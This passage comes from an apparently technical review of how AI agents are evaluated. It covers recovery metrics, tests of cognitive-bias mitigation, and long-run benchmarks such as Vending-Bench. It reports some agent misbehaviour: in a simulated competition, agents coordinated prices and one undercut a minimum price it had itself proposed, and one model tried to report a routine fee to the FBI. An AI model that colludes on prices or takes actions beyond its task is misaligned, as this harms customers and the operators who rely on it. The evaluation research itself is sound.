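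The failure rate also depends on the field and on how the task describes its rules. On 16 genetics tasks with a detailed protocol, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions. Nine of the ten errors still came after a correct check.

### Failures that recur on every attempt

On 18 of the DMAIC-Bench tasks, a failed check means that the agent should switch to a different analysis. Each model attempted every task three times, and eight of the 13 models never completed any of these 18. The best model completed four at least once and two all three times. In 216 of the 234 first attempts, the agent's own control chart showed that the process was unstable, but the agent still calculated whether the process could meet its specification.

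A majority vote would correct neither these errors nor the repeated wrong verdicts on hospital patients described earlier. Some of the recurring failures may be harmless calculations that are later discarded in the report, so an evaluator should read a few reports before deciding how serious the problem is.

On 31 other tasks, the right course was to stop. Astra completed 10 of them on all three attempts and never completed the other 21. Kimi-K3 completed 11 at least once but only 3 of those on every attempt. The two models differed in the same way on the Thinkingbox tasks.

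### Measuring recovery

Agents that make different mistakes face different recovery problems. An agent that avoids easy errors may be left with only hard ones, which makes its recovery rate look poor. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator can save the state of a failed run and restart every agent from there. Injecting tool faults also tests recovery, but only from problems the evaluator thought to create.

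From each saved state, the evaluator can try several recovery actions, such as retrying the step, checking the work so far or handing over to another agent. Some evaluators then report how often the same action, or the same set of tied actions, comes out best in independent tests. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this agreement does not measure whether recovery works.

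Suppose a test runs each of two recovery actions once. The table compares a case where the actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time with one where they succeed 20% and 10% of the time.

| | 90% and 80% | 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better action succeeds | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Only the worse action succeeds | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Tie | 74% | 74% |
| Two independent tests agree | 59% | 59% |
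| Average success rate | 85% | 15% |

The agreement is the same in both cases because swapping successes and failures turns one case into the other, and two actions tie whether both succeed or both fail. This holds for any number of trials, so running more won't reveal which case applies unless the evaluator also reports the success rate.

Repeated tests of recovery actions can agree often even when the actions almost never work. Xu and colleagues tried three recovery actions eight times each on 12 failed command-line runs from the RecoveryBench benchmark, using three versions of GPT-5.6, for a total of 864 attempts. With one trial per action, independent tests of the Luna version agreed 85.4% of the time, but the actions they selected succeeded only 1.4% of the time in fresh runs. Whenever two tests agreed, all the actions had failed in both.

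The low success rate is weaker evidence that these models can't recover, because it partly measures whether they can follow the test's protocol. In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model did not follow the protocol, and these attempts counted as failures.

Agreement was misleading in a different way in planning tasks, where recovery usually worked. For the Terra version, agreement fell from 40.4% with one trial per action to 8.3% with four, while the success rate of the selected actions stayed at about 76%. The extra trials had broken ties between actions that were about equally good. The Sol version had both the highest agreement and the highest success rate on these tasks, so high agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign.

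Xu and colleagues propose reporting four quantities, all of which an evaluator can calculate from data already collected:

- Agreement: how often independent tests select the same best action or tied set.
- All-zero fraction: how often they agree only because every action failed in both.
- Held-out success: how often the selected action succeeds in runs that played no part in selecting it.
- Pooled success: the average success rate of all the actions.

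The evaluator should also record which saved state each attempt started from. Shuffling these records in a separate test changed 8% to 13% of the conclusions about individual cases, although each action's overall results stayed the same.

Proving which recovery action is best can take far more runs than most evaluations have. In simulations, 128 trials per action were nearly always enough to confirm a 40-point difference in success rate, but even 512 almost never confirmed a six-point difference. Choosing the wrong action when the difference is that small would lower the success rate by only six points, so the extra runs may be better used to test more kinds of failure.

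## Testing whether bias mitigation improves robustness or the average

Some of an agent's recurring failures come from cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Psychologists first described them in people, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

Anchoring pulls an estimate towards the first number seen. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is first asked whether a disease affects more or less than 80% of people. The model's own estimate is then higher than when the question uses a low number.

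Framing changes a decision by describing the same options differently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a classic pair of questions. In one, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

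Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing plan because of what has already gone into it. For example, a coding agent might keep patching a broken design when starting again would be quicker.

A cognitive bias can cause statistical bias, which is the part of an agent's error that is the same in every run, or variance, which is the part that changes between runs. Suppose an agent estimates a fair price after a web search, and anchoring on the first price it sees moves its estimate $10 up or down. If the first price is always high, the estimate is always $10 too high, and all of the error is statistical bias. If the first price is equally likely to be high or low, the same amount of anchoring produces errors that average zero, and all of the error is variance.

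Researchers have tried several ways to reduce cognitive biases:

- A warning in the prompt describes the bias or tells the model to reason carefully.
- In self-review, the model checks its own prompt or draft and rewrites it before answering.
- Randomised starting points replace a fixed first proposal with a random one, so the same anchor doesn't influence every run.
- A second model, usually one trained to reason at length, makes the final decision from the first model's record.
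- Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, pushing them in a direction that researchers associate with less biased answers.

### Why an average can miss a useful mitigation

Suppose a bias affects an agent only when a customer opens with a wrong price, which happens in 5% of episodes. The agent fails in 60% of those episodes, and a mitigation cuts this to 20%. Over 10,000 episodes, the mitigation would reduce the number of failures in those episodes from 300 to 100.

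The mean success rate would rise by only two points (0.05 × 40). If it starts near 80% and the evaluator runs 200 ordinary episodes with the mitigation and 200 without, the standard error of the difference is four points. Only about ten episodes in each group would contain the trigger. Detecting a two-point rise would take about 6,400 episodes per group, by the approximation used earlier for comparing two agents.

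With 200 triggered episodes per group, the difference is 40 points and the standard error is about 4.5, so the effect is clear. Even with 20 triggered episodes per group, the chance of detecting it would be about 80%.

How much the mitigation helps in use depends on how often the trigger occurs. Testing only triggered episodes doesn't measure that frequency, so an operator has to get it from records of real requests. If customers quoted a wrong price in only 0.5% of episodes, the same mitigation would raise the mean by 0.2 points.

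### Crossing the mitigation with the trigger

The evaluator also needs to know what the mitigation does when there is no bias to correct. This requires four groups of runs. In the example, if the agent succeeds in 82% of untriggered episodes and the mitigation doesn't affect them, the results would be:

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation off | 82% | 40% |
| Mitigation on | 82% | 80% |

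The trigger lowers the score by 42 points without the mitigation but only two points with it, so the agent has become more robust to this bias. Suppose another mitigation gave scores of 87% without the trigger and 45% with it. The average would rise by five points, but the trigger would still lower the score by 42. That mitigation would improve performance in general but leave the agent just as vulnerable to the bias.

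Because the trigger is a perturbation, each scenario that contains the trigger needs an otherwise identical version without it. Running each version several times shows whether the mitigation removes failures that happen every time or only occasional ones.

Any added text can change a model's answers, so testing a warning also requires a placebo, a neutral prompt of the same length. Huang and colleagues encountered a similar confound when they trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether the model was in a biased or a debiased condition. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but mainly because only the debiased prompts began with an extra instruction. They then rewrote the prompts so that both conditions contained similar guidance and differed only in whether it encouraged the bias.

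Other mitigations need different placebos. The placebo for activation steering is a random direction of the same strength. The placebo for a second model is a second attempt by the first model, and the placebo for a random starting point is a fixed one with the same average.

The check for harm in untriggered episodes can need far more runs than the test of the benefit. In the example, a loss of 2.1 points in those episodes would cancel the whole gain, because they make up 95% of all episodes. With 200 untriggered episodes per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7.5 points either side of the estimate, so the check could easily find "no significant harm" despite a loss that large. Detecting a 2.1-point loss would take over 5,000 episodes per group. Running both versions of the agent on the same scenarios can reduce this to about 900 pairs if their results differ on only 5%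 of scenarios.

### A second model for the final diagnosis

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), the study closest to this design, is about patients who have already diagnosed themselves. It used 1,273 multiple-choice cases based on the US medical licensing exam, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patient. In standard consultations the patient described the case fully, and in biased ones it insisted on a wrong answer and emphasised the symptoms that fitted it. The model under test talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose an answer.

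In the mitigated version, the reasoning model o1-mini read the conversation and chose the answer instead. The table shows average accuracy over three passes through all the cases, first without o1-mini and then with it.

| First model | Standard patient | Biased patient | Points lost to the patient's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% → 81.0% | 65.8% → 75.5% | 7.0 → 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% → 78.5% | 48.5% → 67.3% | 19.5 → 11.2 |
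| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% → 78.3% | 35.5% → 65.8% | 25.8 → 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% → 85.2% | 73.8% → 72.8% | 8.5 → 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% → 77.8% | 47.5% → 67.2% | 22.0 → 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% → 78.5% | 25.0% → 63.7% | 39.0 → 14.8 |

With biased patients, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for every model except GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues divide these gains by the accuracy originally lost to bias and report recoveries of about 90% to 140%. This overstates the gain in robustness, because o1-mini also did better with standard patients. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reported recovery is 139%, but accuracy rose by 8.2 points with standard patients and 9.7 with biased ones, so the loss from bias fell only from 7.0 points to 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more robust, since its loss from bias fell by 24 points.

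GPT-4o became less robust with the second model, which raised its accuracy by 2.9 points with standard patients but lowered it by 1.0 point with biased ones. The one-point fall could be noise, but the bias reduced accuracy by 3.9 points more than before, which is well outside the variation between passes. If 5% of patients were biased in this way, average accuracy would still rise by 2.7 points, and someone who saw only the average would conclude that the second model had helped with both kinds of patient.

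When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation itself, it scored 87.2% with standard patients and 85.1% with biased ones. It did much worse when it only read another model's conversation with a biased patient. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's framing persists in the transcript. A reviewer that depends on a biased transcript may therefore inherit part of the bias.

In the same study, the share of wrong diagnoses that matched the patient's mistaken belief ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Random errors would match it a third of the time, but that baseline is probably too low. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, so models would tend to pick it even without a biased patient. A better baseline would be how often they picked it in standard consultations.

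The test deliberately used patients who never changed their minds, so the losses may be larger than in ordinary consultations. The models date from 2024 and only talked and chose an answer.

### Warnings can help, do nothing or backfire

Zuo and colleagues also tried three prompts with biased patients. Telling the model to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points, depending on the model. Telling it to separate objective from subjective information changed accuracy by −7.0 to +2.5 points. Telling it to consider all relevant medical aspects had the most consistent effect, raising accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

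That last prompt doesn't mention bias, so it may simply have improved diagnosis in general. The published comparison of prompts covers only biased patients, and results with standard patients would show whether the prompt helps with them too.

Lowering the temperature to make answers less random didn't protect models from the bias. It cut Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy with biased patients by 13.3 points. If a model already leans towards the patient's wrong answer, less randomness can make it choose that answer more often.

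Bini and colleagues tested prompts on economic decisions. They gave 16 questions from psychology to 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, none newer than GPT-4o, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. They called an answer rational if it followed expected-utility theory or the laws of probability, and human-like if it repeated the usual human mistake.

Adding a sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor increased rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs, though the increase for beliefs is only weakly significant. A sentence of similar length that told the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor reduced rational answers about preferences by 3.9%. These opposite effects show that the content of the sentence matters, though a neutral sentence would have been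 a better placebo.

Longer instructions did worse. On three questions about risky choices, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't reduce bias. Adding a summary of common human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29% and raised human-like ones by about 20%.

Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The summary may instead have given the models a description of human behaviour to imitate. Testing a neutral text of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations. All the questions were ones that tend to mislead people, so the experiment couldn't show whether the prompts harm ordinary decisions.

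The rational-investor sentence also increased the share of answers given with more than 90% confidence by 6.6%. If an operator uses low confidence to choose which decisions to check, the sentence could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Huang and colleagues tested warnings on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and found that the warnings worked for some biases and not others. They made the models much less likely to choose whichever option came first, improving a measure of independence from position by 40.5%. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk costs. An operator therefore can't assume that a warning that fixes one bias is safe for another.

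### Self-review and planted hints

*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of self-review called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. The model splits its prompt into sentences and looks for signs of bias. If it finds any, it identifies the type, rewrites the prompt and checks again. It answers the question only when it finds no more bias.

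The researchers tested this on questions about finance, medicine and law, each with two possible answers. They added sentences that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, for example by claiming that most people chose it or that the right answer carried a severe penalty if it was wrong. Some prompts contained one such hint and others contained several.

When the prompt contained several hints at once, GPT-4o got none of 100 medical questions right, and a warning about bias made no difference. Having the model rewrite the prompt once raised accuracy to 77%, and repeating the procedure raised it to 88%. The extra rounds mattered more for a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 71% on the same kind of prompt with the full procedure and 35% without the step that checks for remaining bias.

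These are large improvements, but every hint pointed to the wrong answer. With only two options, a method that always chose the opposite of the hint would score 100%. In real use, a majority opinion is often good evidence, particularly when the majority are doctors. The test should therefore also include the same kinds of hints pointing to the right answer, and some prompts with no hint. The main results cover neither case, so they don't show whether the procedure also removes useful information.

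Lyu and colleagues report average accuracy for single answers at temperature 0, so their results don't measure variation between runs. The models made no multi-step decisions except when reviewing their own prompts.

### Steering a model's activations

For activation steering, Huang and colleagues gave a model many pairs of prompts, one encouraging a bias and the other discouraging it. They subtracted the average activations for the discouraging prompts from those for the encouraging ones. The result is a direction v in the space of activations. While the model answers a new question, the software changes its activations h at one layer:

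new h = h − α × v

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering reduced the bias score, the share of answers that were biased, by 26% to 32% in Llama and Qwen.

They then tested the steered models on 25 other benchmarks, a much broader check for harm than in the other studies. Llama lost less than one point on average. Qwen lost 19.0 points with steering against judgement biases and 10.8 with steering against information-processing biases, but about one point or less for social and response biases. Whether steering is worth using therefore depends on both the model and the bias.

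In the placebo test, random directions also reduced the bias score, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the directions capture something general about bias. But since random directions did almost as well, much of the effect may come from disturbing the model's usual answers, whatever the direction.

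The reported reduction may also be too large. For each model, the team tried 31 steering strengths at each of three layers, or 93 settings, using 100 samples per family of biases. The best of 93 noisy results will usually look better than it is, so the chosen setting needs a test on fresh questions. The team also used temperature 0, as Lyu and colleagues did, so the team's tests don't show how often a steered model has an unusually bad run.

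### Randomised starting points in network negotiations

Two studies of mobile-network management tested mitigations on agents that negotiate over several rounds. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) simulated two agents sharing radio bandwidth and computing power. One represented ordinary mobile broadband, and the other traffic that needs very fast and reliable delivery. A small language model made the proposals, with up to five rounds per negotiation.

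In the baseline, each agent started near the amount it was predicted to need. In the mitigated version, the software drew the first proposal at random from a range around a lower target. Over 200 trials, the random starting points raised energy savings to as much as 25%. Average delays increased, but the paper reports that both versions kept delays within their limits.

An agent with a randomised starting point is no less anchored, but its error varies between runs instead of staying constant, as with the random first price in the web-search example. Averaging can't reduce that error when an agreement takes effect after a single negotiation.

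A simpler explanation for the energy savings is probably that the agents usually began by asking for less. The most likely random proposal was about 7% below the predicted need for the fast traffic and 14% below it for broadband. Comparing random proposals with a fixed starting point at the same lower level would show how much of the saving came from randomness. To test for anchoring itself, the evaluator could run otherwise identical negotiations from high and low starting points and compare the final agreements.

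The study measures tail delays with CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, but it calculates CVaR from the mean:

CVaR = mean delay × (1 − ln α)

Here α is the fraction of cases counted as the worst. The formula assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so for the fast traffic, where α is 0.00001, CVaR is always about 12.5 times the mean. It therefore can't reveal a mitigation that improves the average delay but worsens the tail. The simulated traffic also included sudden bursts, which may not fit an exponential distribution.

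The trials measured too few time steps to observe rare events directly. Each trial ended with ten measured steps, for at most 2,000 per version, so an event that happens once in 100,000 steps would probably not appear.

The paper does have some direct evidence about bad outcomes. It plots the full distribution of the value loss it attributes to anchoring, and reports that random starting points lowered the median loss and eliminated the extreme losses. Evaluators need this kind of comparison, though here too the lower starting proposals could have caused the improvement.

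*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar anchoring test and another on memory. Agents can rely too much on recent negotiations or on ones that support their current plan, so the researchers built a shared memory that gives extra weight to past failures. Compared with agents that had no memory, delays fell to a fifth and energy savings rose by roughly 40%. These gains include the benefit of having any memory at all. Comparing the new memory with an ordinary one would isolate the effect of removing the bias.

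### Escalation depends on the social setting

An evaluator can also miss a bias by testing the agent in the wrong setting. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on escalation of commitment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model acted as a finance executive, put $10 million into one of two company divisions, and later had $20 million more to divide between them.

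People in the original experiment invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave less to a failing division it had chosen itself (an average of $4.65 million, and never more than $8 million) than to one a predecessor had chosen (an average of $5.18 million). As an adviser, it never supported an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division.

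The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision for three rounds. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. Longer discussion alone can't explain this gap, because both kinds of pair had three rounds. But it could explain part of the difference between the pairs and a model acting alone, so a single model with three rounds to reconsider would be a useful control.

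The paper's figures for this experiment need checking. The paper lists the average share of money given to one division as 0.462 in one group, 0.992 in the other, and 0.487 overall. These three averages can't all be correct when the groups are nearly equal in size. The group figures appear to repeat the escalation rates.

In a final experiment, the model played an executive who had supported a failing division for over 20 years. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the prompt also tied the character's stock options to the division and included a divorce and a child's tuition fees, so self-interest could explain some of the apparent escalation.

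Barkett and colleagues didn't test a mitigation, but their results suggest that if an agent will work with others, a mitigation test should include runs with a trigger in which it does so. An evaluator who tested o4-mini working alone would have found almost no escalation to reduce, and might have concluded that a useful mitigation did nothing.

Debate may also be a risky way to mitigate bias. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, debate between several copies of GPT-4o made the model more likely to follow a false claim about what most people thought. Its accuracy on prompts containing such claims fell from 87% to 72% in finance, from 63% to 33% in medicine and from 85% to 55% in law.

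### Fewer bad runs or a better average

A mitigation can prevent serious failures without changing the mean, or raise the mean while causing more serious failures. Suppose an evaluator tests two mitigations on a refund agent, each over 1,000 triggered runs.

| | No mitigation | Mitigation X | Mitigation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 800 | 800 | 850 |
| Harmless failure | 190 | 199 | 120 |
| Money sent to the wrong person | 10 | 1 | 30 |

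Compared with no mitigation, X reduces wrong payments from 10 to 1 without changing the mean success rate. Y raises the mean success rate by adding 50 successes, but it also increases wrong payments from 10 to 30. Y is therefore worth using only if the harm from a wrong payment is less than the value of 2.5 successes.

None of the studies in this section properly tests whether bias mitigation improves robustness or average performance, because none reports how often serious failures occur with and without the mitigation, both when the trigger is present and when it is absent.

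| Study | Bias score | Average performance | Variation between runs | Tail | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Errors that match the patient's belief | Accuracy | Between three full passes | No | Three rounds of conversation |
| Bini and colleagues | Human-like answers | Rational answers | Repeated runs, reported as averages | No | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | No | Accuracy | No | No | No |
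| Huang and colleagues | Biased answers | Accuracy on 25 benchmarks | No | No | No |
| Chergui and colleagues (2026) | Loss attributed to anchoring | Energy and delay | Distribution over trials | CVaR calculated from the mean | Up to five rounds |
| Barkett and colleagues (no mitigation) | Escalation rate | Money allocated | Standard deviation | No | Three rounds in one experiment |

GPT-4o's result with the second medical model comes closest to showing a higher average alongside worse performance in the cases that matter most. But the study counts every wrong diagnosis equally, so it can't show whether dangerous misdiagnoses became more common.

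Existing data could answer part of the question without new runs. Bini and colleagues have 100 answers per model to each question, which is enough to show whether a prompt corrected mistakes a model made every time or only occasional ones. Zuo and colleagues could count the cases that a model got wrong in all three passes, with and without the second model. Doctors could then rate how dangerous each wrong answer would be for a patient.

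## What short simulated evaluations leave out

Most of the bias-mitigation tests lasted for a single answer or a few rounds of conversation, and all of them took place in artificial settings. A short test can end before a failure has had time to develop, and a simulation can lack whatever would cause the failure or make it harmful. Longer runs help only with the first problem. For example, simulated customers who can't send messages will never talk an agent into a ruinous discount, however long the simulation lasts.

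### Vending-Bench: easy steps and long runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could keep a simple business going. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, refill the machine, set prices and collect the money. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

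| | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than twice the human's result, but in at least one run it sold nothing at all.

Derailments usually began when the agent wrongly assumed, on the morning of a delivery date, that its order had arrived, though it was due later that day. The attempt to restock failed, and the agent looked for an elaborate explanation instead of waiting. In one run, Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed that it was still paying a $2 fee, and tried to report the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages.

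A short test would have caught some of these failures and missed others. Sonnet's shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days, but on average its sales stopped after 102 days and o3-mini's after 86.

The results count against the simple explanation that agents fail when their context (the text a model can read at one time) fills up. Backlund and Petersson limited the context to the last 30,000 tokens. Sonnet's context was full after 51 days on average, about 50 days before its sales stopped, while two other models stopped selling before theirs was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. However, nine averages are weak evidence about a correlation, and agents may still have failed because old messages had dropped out of the context.

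The current version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The headline score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs, so readers need the individual balances to see whether one run collapsed.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competition between three agents in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. The rules have changed too much to compare this balance with the 2025 results, but the failures also look different. An agent that fixes prices may be running its business coherently, and the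 higher prices could raise its score, so an evaluator has to count price fixing as a rule violation, separately from the balance.

### Late failures and rising risk

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku could start well and then fail in much shorter runs. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near 100 while both drifted at random. At each of 100 steps, it chose how much, if anything, to add to each. In one run, GPT-4o mini did this well for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity, which ended 227 above its target. In another run, it added more and more until the quantity was almost 11,000 above target.

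These failures began when the context was far from full, and both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to manage. A 40-step test would have recorded the first of the failed runs as a success.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published examples to illustrate types of failure and don't report how often each type occurred. Their results also don't show whether the risk of failure rises during a run. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, about half of its runs would get through 68 steps without failing, and 63% would fail by step 100. Many failures would therefore come after many successful steps even though the risk never changed.

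An evaluator can measure the risk by recording when each run first fails, then calculating the failure rate in each period among the runs that had not yet failed. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail in the first 25 steps and 16 fail in the next 25. The risk is 20% in both periods, because only 80 runs remain at the start of the second. If 24 had failed in the second period, the risk would have risen to 30%.

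### Success on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) deliberately varied task length. It tested ten open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. The table shows average results in the simpler scaffold.

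| Time a person would need | Mean success rate | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 0.81 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 0.66 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% | 0.61 |
| Over 2 hours | 53% | 0.59 |

The decline in performance on longer tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. One reason is that the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent needs. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

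Even the longest runs were short compared with those in Vending-Bench. The paper gives the limit as 50 steps in one place and 70 in another. With either limit, some agents may have failed only because they ran out of steps.

Results on short tasks could still mislead someone choosing a model. Qwen3 30B did slightly better than Llama 3.3 70B on the shortest tasks but about 20 points worse on the longest. The paper also reports that GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest, but this example is less certain because a second table in the paper ranks it fourth on both.

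A short test could also lead to the wrong conclusion about a change to the scaffold. The second scaffold let agents save notes and showed them those notes at every step. In early results on tasks of up to 30 minutes, this seemed to help two Llama models slightly. On tasks of over 30 minutes, it helped none of the ten models and lowered Kimi K2.5's partial credit by 0.14. Khanal and colleagues suggest that the growing notes used up steps and context.

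### Are the new measures independent of the mean?

Khanal and colleagues propose four measures that they say capture what pass@1 misses. The first, the reliability decay curve, is defined as pass^k plotted against task length, but the published curves plot the mean success rate instead. These curves are useful for showing how the mean changes with length, but they don't separate consistency from the mean. An evaluator could separate the two by calculating the adjusted index described earlier for each length.

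The second measure is the variance amplification factor:

variance amplification = variance of results on long tasks / variance of results on short tasks

In the reported results, long tasks are those over 30 minutes. The four strongest models had values between 2.37 and 2.60, and the other six had values of 1.26 or less. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high value indicates capability, and advise choosing models that also have a high success rate on long tasks.

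The mean success rates explain most of this pattern, because pass/fail results with success rate p have variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50%. The last column below gives the factor predicted from the two success rates alone.

| Model | Success, up to 30 minutes | Success, over 30 minutes | Reported factor | Predicted from the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
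| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

On long tasks, a strong model's variance rises because its success rate falls towards 50%, while a weak model's variance shrinks because its success rate falls towards zero. If MiniMax M2.5's success rate on long tasks improved from 83% to 94%, its variance factor would drop to about 1, and anyone following the paper's advice would count the improvement against the model.

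The paper's graceful degradation score gives partial credit. Each task has several parts, with weights that add up to 1. In one software task, the agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause of a slow database query, 0.35 for fixing it, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The score follows the mean closely but adds some information. On tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in only 39% of runs but earned an average of 0.55. The score is a poor measure of harm, because an agent that fixes the query and passes the tests but corrupts the data could still earn 0.80.

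The meltdown onset point is meant to mark the step at which an agent stops behaving coherently. It uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which measures how varied they are:

entropy = −sum over tools of (share of calls × log₂ of that share)

A meltdown begins when the entropy of the tools used in five calls exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls to the same tool have an entropy of 0. Two calls to each of two tools and one to a third give 1.52 bits, and four different tools in five calls give 1.92. The rule therefore flags any agent that uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied set of calls.

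A competent programmer might trigger the rule by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it, running the tests and reading the file again. An agent that repeats one failed call forever would never trigger it, although the paper counts such loops as meltdowns. The 1,300 messages that o3-mini produced without a working tool call would not trigger it either.

DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had some of the best results on the longest tasks but also the highest meltdown rates on those tasks, 19% and 13%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to ambitious strategies that go wrong. A simpler explanation is that these models use a wider variety of tools. Reading a sample of the flagged runs would help decide between these explanations.

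### Extrapolating from short tasks

If an agent fails at a constant rate λ per unit of time, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

success rate = e^(−λt)

The length it completes with success rate s is therefore −ln(s)/λ. Dividing the 80% length by the 50% length cancels λ:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for separate steps that each have the same chance of success. The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake.

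Small errors in a success rate measured on short tasks become large when it is used to forecast performance on longer ones. If the failure rate is constant, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 15-minute tasks should succeed on 44% of four-hour tasks (0.95¹⁶). But if the 95% comes from 100 independent runs, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 89% to 98%, and the forecast could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%. That range doesn't account for the risk that the failure rate isn't constant.

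METR's results don't fit the simple formula, which assumes a constant failure rate. On its older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, or 0.09 times as long. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 0.32 times as long, or about 93 minutes.

METR's curve combines many tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. This mix could produce the curve even if the risk of failure doesn't fall during a run, so the curve doesn't show that an agent which gets through the first half hour is fairly safe. Suppose 40% of tasks are hard for an agent and 60% are easy. On hard tasks, its chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of task length, and on easy ones it halves with every 18 hours. The failure rate is constant for both kinds, yet the combined success rate is 80% at 28 minutes and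 50% at about 4 hours 46 minutes, which is very close to METR's result.

In this example, the combined curve falls quickly at first because the agent soon fails the hard tasks, then slowly because its remaining successes are nearly all on easy ones. Measuring how risk changes within a run therefore requires repeated runs of the same task, rather than success rates on tasks of different lengths.

### Do errors compound?

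Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

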